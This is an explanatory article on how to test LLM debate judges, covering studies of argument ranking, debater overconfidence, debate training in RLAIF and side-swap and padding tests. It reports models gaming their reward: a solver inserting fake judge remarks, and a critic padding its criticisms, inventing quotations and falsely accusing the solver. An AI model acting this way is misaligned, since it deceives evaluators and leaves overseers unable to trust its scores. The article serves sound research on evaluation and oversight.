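LLMs might be able to work out a debate's structure themselves. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (*Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, 2025) gave four models the text of debates and had them rank the arguments by strength. They compared the rankings with scores calculated from a map of attacks and supports, which the models didn't see. On short online debates, the average correlation was only 0.11 with plain instructions, but rose to 0.46 with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The models did worse on longer debates. On an act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* that contains 33 arguments, the best correlation was 0.28.

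All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Low agreement with the calculation isn't always a mistake, because the calculation gave every argument the same starting strength regardless of content. If a model put P4 near the bottom because P4 was trivial, it would disagree with the calculation, but its ranking might still be reasonable.

### Telling the judge to look for dropped arguments

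A simpler option is to tell an LLM judge to track replies. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models debated six policy motions and had to quote an opponent's exact words before rebutting them. The judges used five criteria: whether debaters quoted and answered each other's claims, how good the evidence was, whether the logic held, which arguments a side had dropped, and how well each side compared the consequences.

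The quotation rule makes it harder to misrepresent an opponent and lets a judge quickly check whether a reply responds to a claim the opponent made. It doesn't ensure that the reply is good, since Pro could quote the hospital argument perfectly and still answer only "they can take the bus."

After each speech, the debaters also privately estimated their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished more than 75% sure they had won.

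Models' average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% even when they debated copies of themselves, so the increase wasn't just because some expected weaker opponents. When they were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1%. An earlier study of college debaters found average confidence of 65%, so people are overconfident too, though their estimates varied much more. A developer therefore can't replace the judge by asking the debaters who won.

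### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers can also use a judge's score to train the debaters. A model produces many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. The risk is reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes without getting better at the task.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent helps prevent this. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model is trained on an AI judge's scores. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

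In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If a share r of them accepted it, then

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The solver had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or another participant. By 30% through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

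With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher:

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers used as the reward | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics make it look more certain than it is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The steadier accuracy matters more, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

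The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues warn that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Instructions to be honest made little difference. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it earned a higher reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, even though the solver also made accusations and wrote in capital letters.

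*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solver's answers became more accurate during training while the judge's verdicts became less accurate, because the critic learned to attack everything harshly. Better answers therefore don't prove that the scoring works. More rounds of debate may help. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) selected answers by a judge's score without further training, and extra rounds reduced exploitation of the judge where it occurred.

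### Testing the score with sides and order swapped

Developers can look for these weaknesses before they use a score. They need questions with known answers that the judge can't easily work out alone, such as questions about a long story that only the debaters have read. Each pair of systems should debate each question four times, so that each system defends both the right answer and the wrong one, once speaking first and once speaking second.

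Suppose system A and system B do this, and A wins the following shares of its debates. These figures are invented.

| | A speaks first | A speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| A defends the right answer | 90% | 80% |
| A defends the wrong answer | 70% | 60% |

A wins 75% of the debates overall. The right answer wins only 60%, because A still wins 65% of the time when it is wrong. The first speaker wins 55%. If A had always spoken first and defended the right answer, the developers would have seen it win 90% of the debates and might have concluded that the judge was very good at finding the truth.

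Swapping separates the effects of skill, truth and speaking order, which the detective experiment couldn't fully do. But it doesn't show why A wins when A is wrong. A might invent evidence, write more clearly or just make more arguments.

### Adding padding and removing a rebuttal

Developers can find out what affects a score by changing one part of a debate and scoring it again. This doesn't require a known answer, so it works for the car-ban debate. Suppose Con's last speech again includes its decisive reply, that many disabled residents can't board a bus.

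The padding test adds three trivial arguments to Con's first speech: the ban would reduce parking revenue, hurt a car wash and inconvenience couples who want a wedding car. The removal test takes out the reply about boarding the bus. For comparison, a separate version takes out only Con's much less important reply about shoppers driving to the retail park instead.

The coverage figures below follow from the rule. The last column contains invented examples of the scores out of 100 that an LLM judge might give Con for how well it argued overall.

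| Version of the debate | Pro's coverage | Con's coverage | Winner on coverage | Con's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | Pro | 70 |
| Three trivial arguments added | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | Con | 78 |
| No reply about boarding the bus | 1 of 1 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | Pro | 55 |
| No reply about shops | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | Pro | 68 |

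Coverage fails both tests. Adding three trivial sentences turns Con's loss into a win. Removing Con's most important reply doesn't change the score, because it answers Pro's reply about the bus rather than one of Pro's five original arguments. But removing the minor reply about shops lowers Con's score by 20 points.

Counting Pro's reply as a sixth argument would only partly fix this. Con would then have answered four of six arguments, or 67%. Removing either reply would lower coverage to 50%, even though one mattered far more than the other.

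The invented LLM judge passes the removal test, since Con loses 15 points without the decisive reply and only two without the minor one. It seems to fail the padding test, because Con gains eight points from three trivial arguments. Before attributing that gain to the arguments, the developers should add the same number of words without any new argument. If Con's score again rises by eight points, the judge is responding to length. They should also replace each removed reply with repetition to keep the speeches equally long.

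The padding test also gives Pro no chance to answer the extra arguments, because Pro wrote its speech before they existed. The developers should also run a version in which Pro can write a new reply within the same word limit. The first version shows whether the judge rewards padding, and the second shows how much the padding distracts the opponent. If the questions have known answers, the developers should pad the correct side in some debates and the incorrect side in others, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did. The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed any bias only after they had given their verdicts, so the question couldn't influence the verdicts.

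A judge can pass both tests and still be easy to fool. It might ignore the wedding cars but give credit for an invented statistic. It might also lower Con's score when the developers remove the reply about boarding, but only because that reply sounded confident. To check this, the developers could replace that reply with an equally confident false one, such as a claim that the city has no buses. If the score stays at 70 even when the judge has a map of the bus routes, the judge is probably rewarding the form of a rebuttal without checking its content.

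### Reporting four results

The developers should report persuasion, coverage, reasoning quality and correctness separately:

| Result | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | How far listeners' confidence in each answer changes | Whether they moved towards the truth |
| Coverage | The share of the opponent's arguments that a side answers | Whether the answers are any good |
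| Reasoning quality | Marks for each reply from people who have the evidence but not the answer key | Mistakes that all the markers share |
| Correctness | How often the side with the right answer wins | Whether it won by luck or for bad reasons |

Suppose a system answers 95% of its opponents' arguments and persuades most listeners, but reasons badly and wins as often when defending wrong answers as right ones. Averaging its scores on these four measures could make it look respectable, while reporting them separately would show that it is good at winning but doesn't help find the truth.

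The report should also name the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that the same answers can get different scores from different judging models. Stronger judges were less biased towards long answers and answers in a particular position, but still showed some bias. Asking the same model repeatedly added little when it kept making the same mistakes. The developers should therefore repeat the tests with judges from different companies.

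If developers use the score for training, they should also repeat the tests on the debaters' latest speeches as training goes on, because debaters can learn to fool a judge that never changes.
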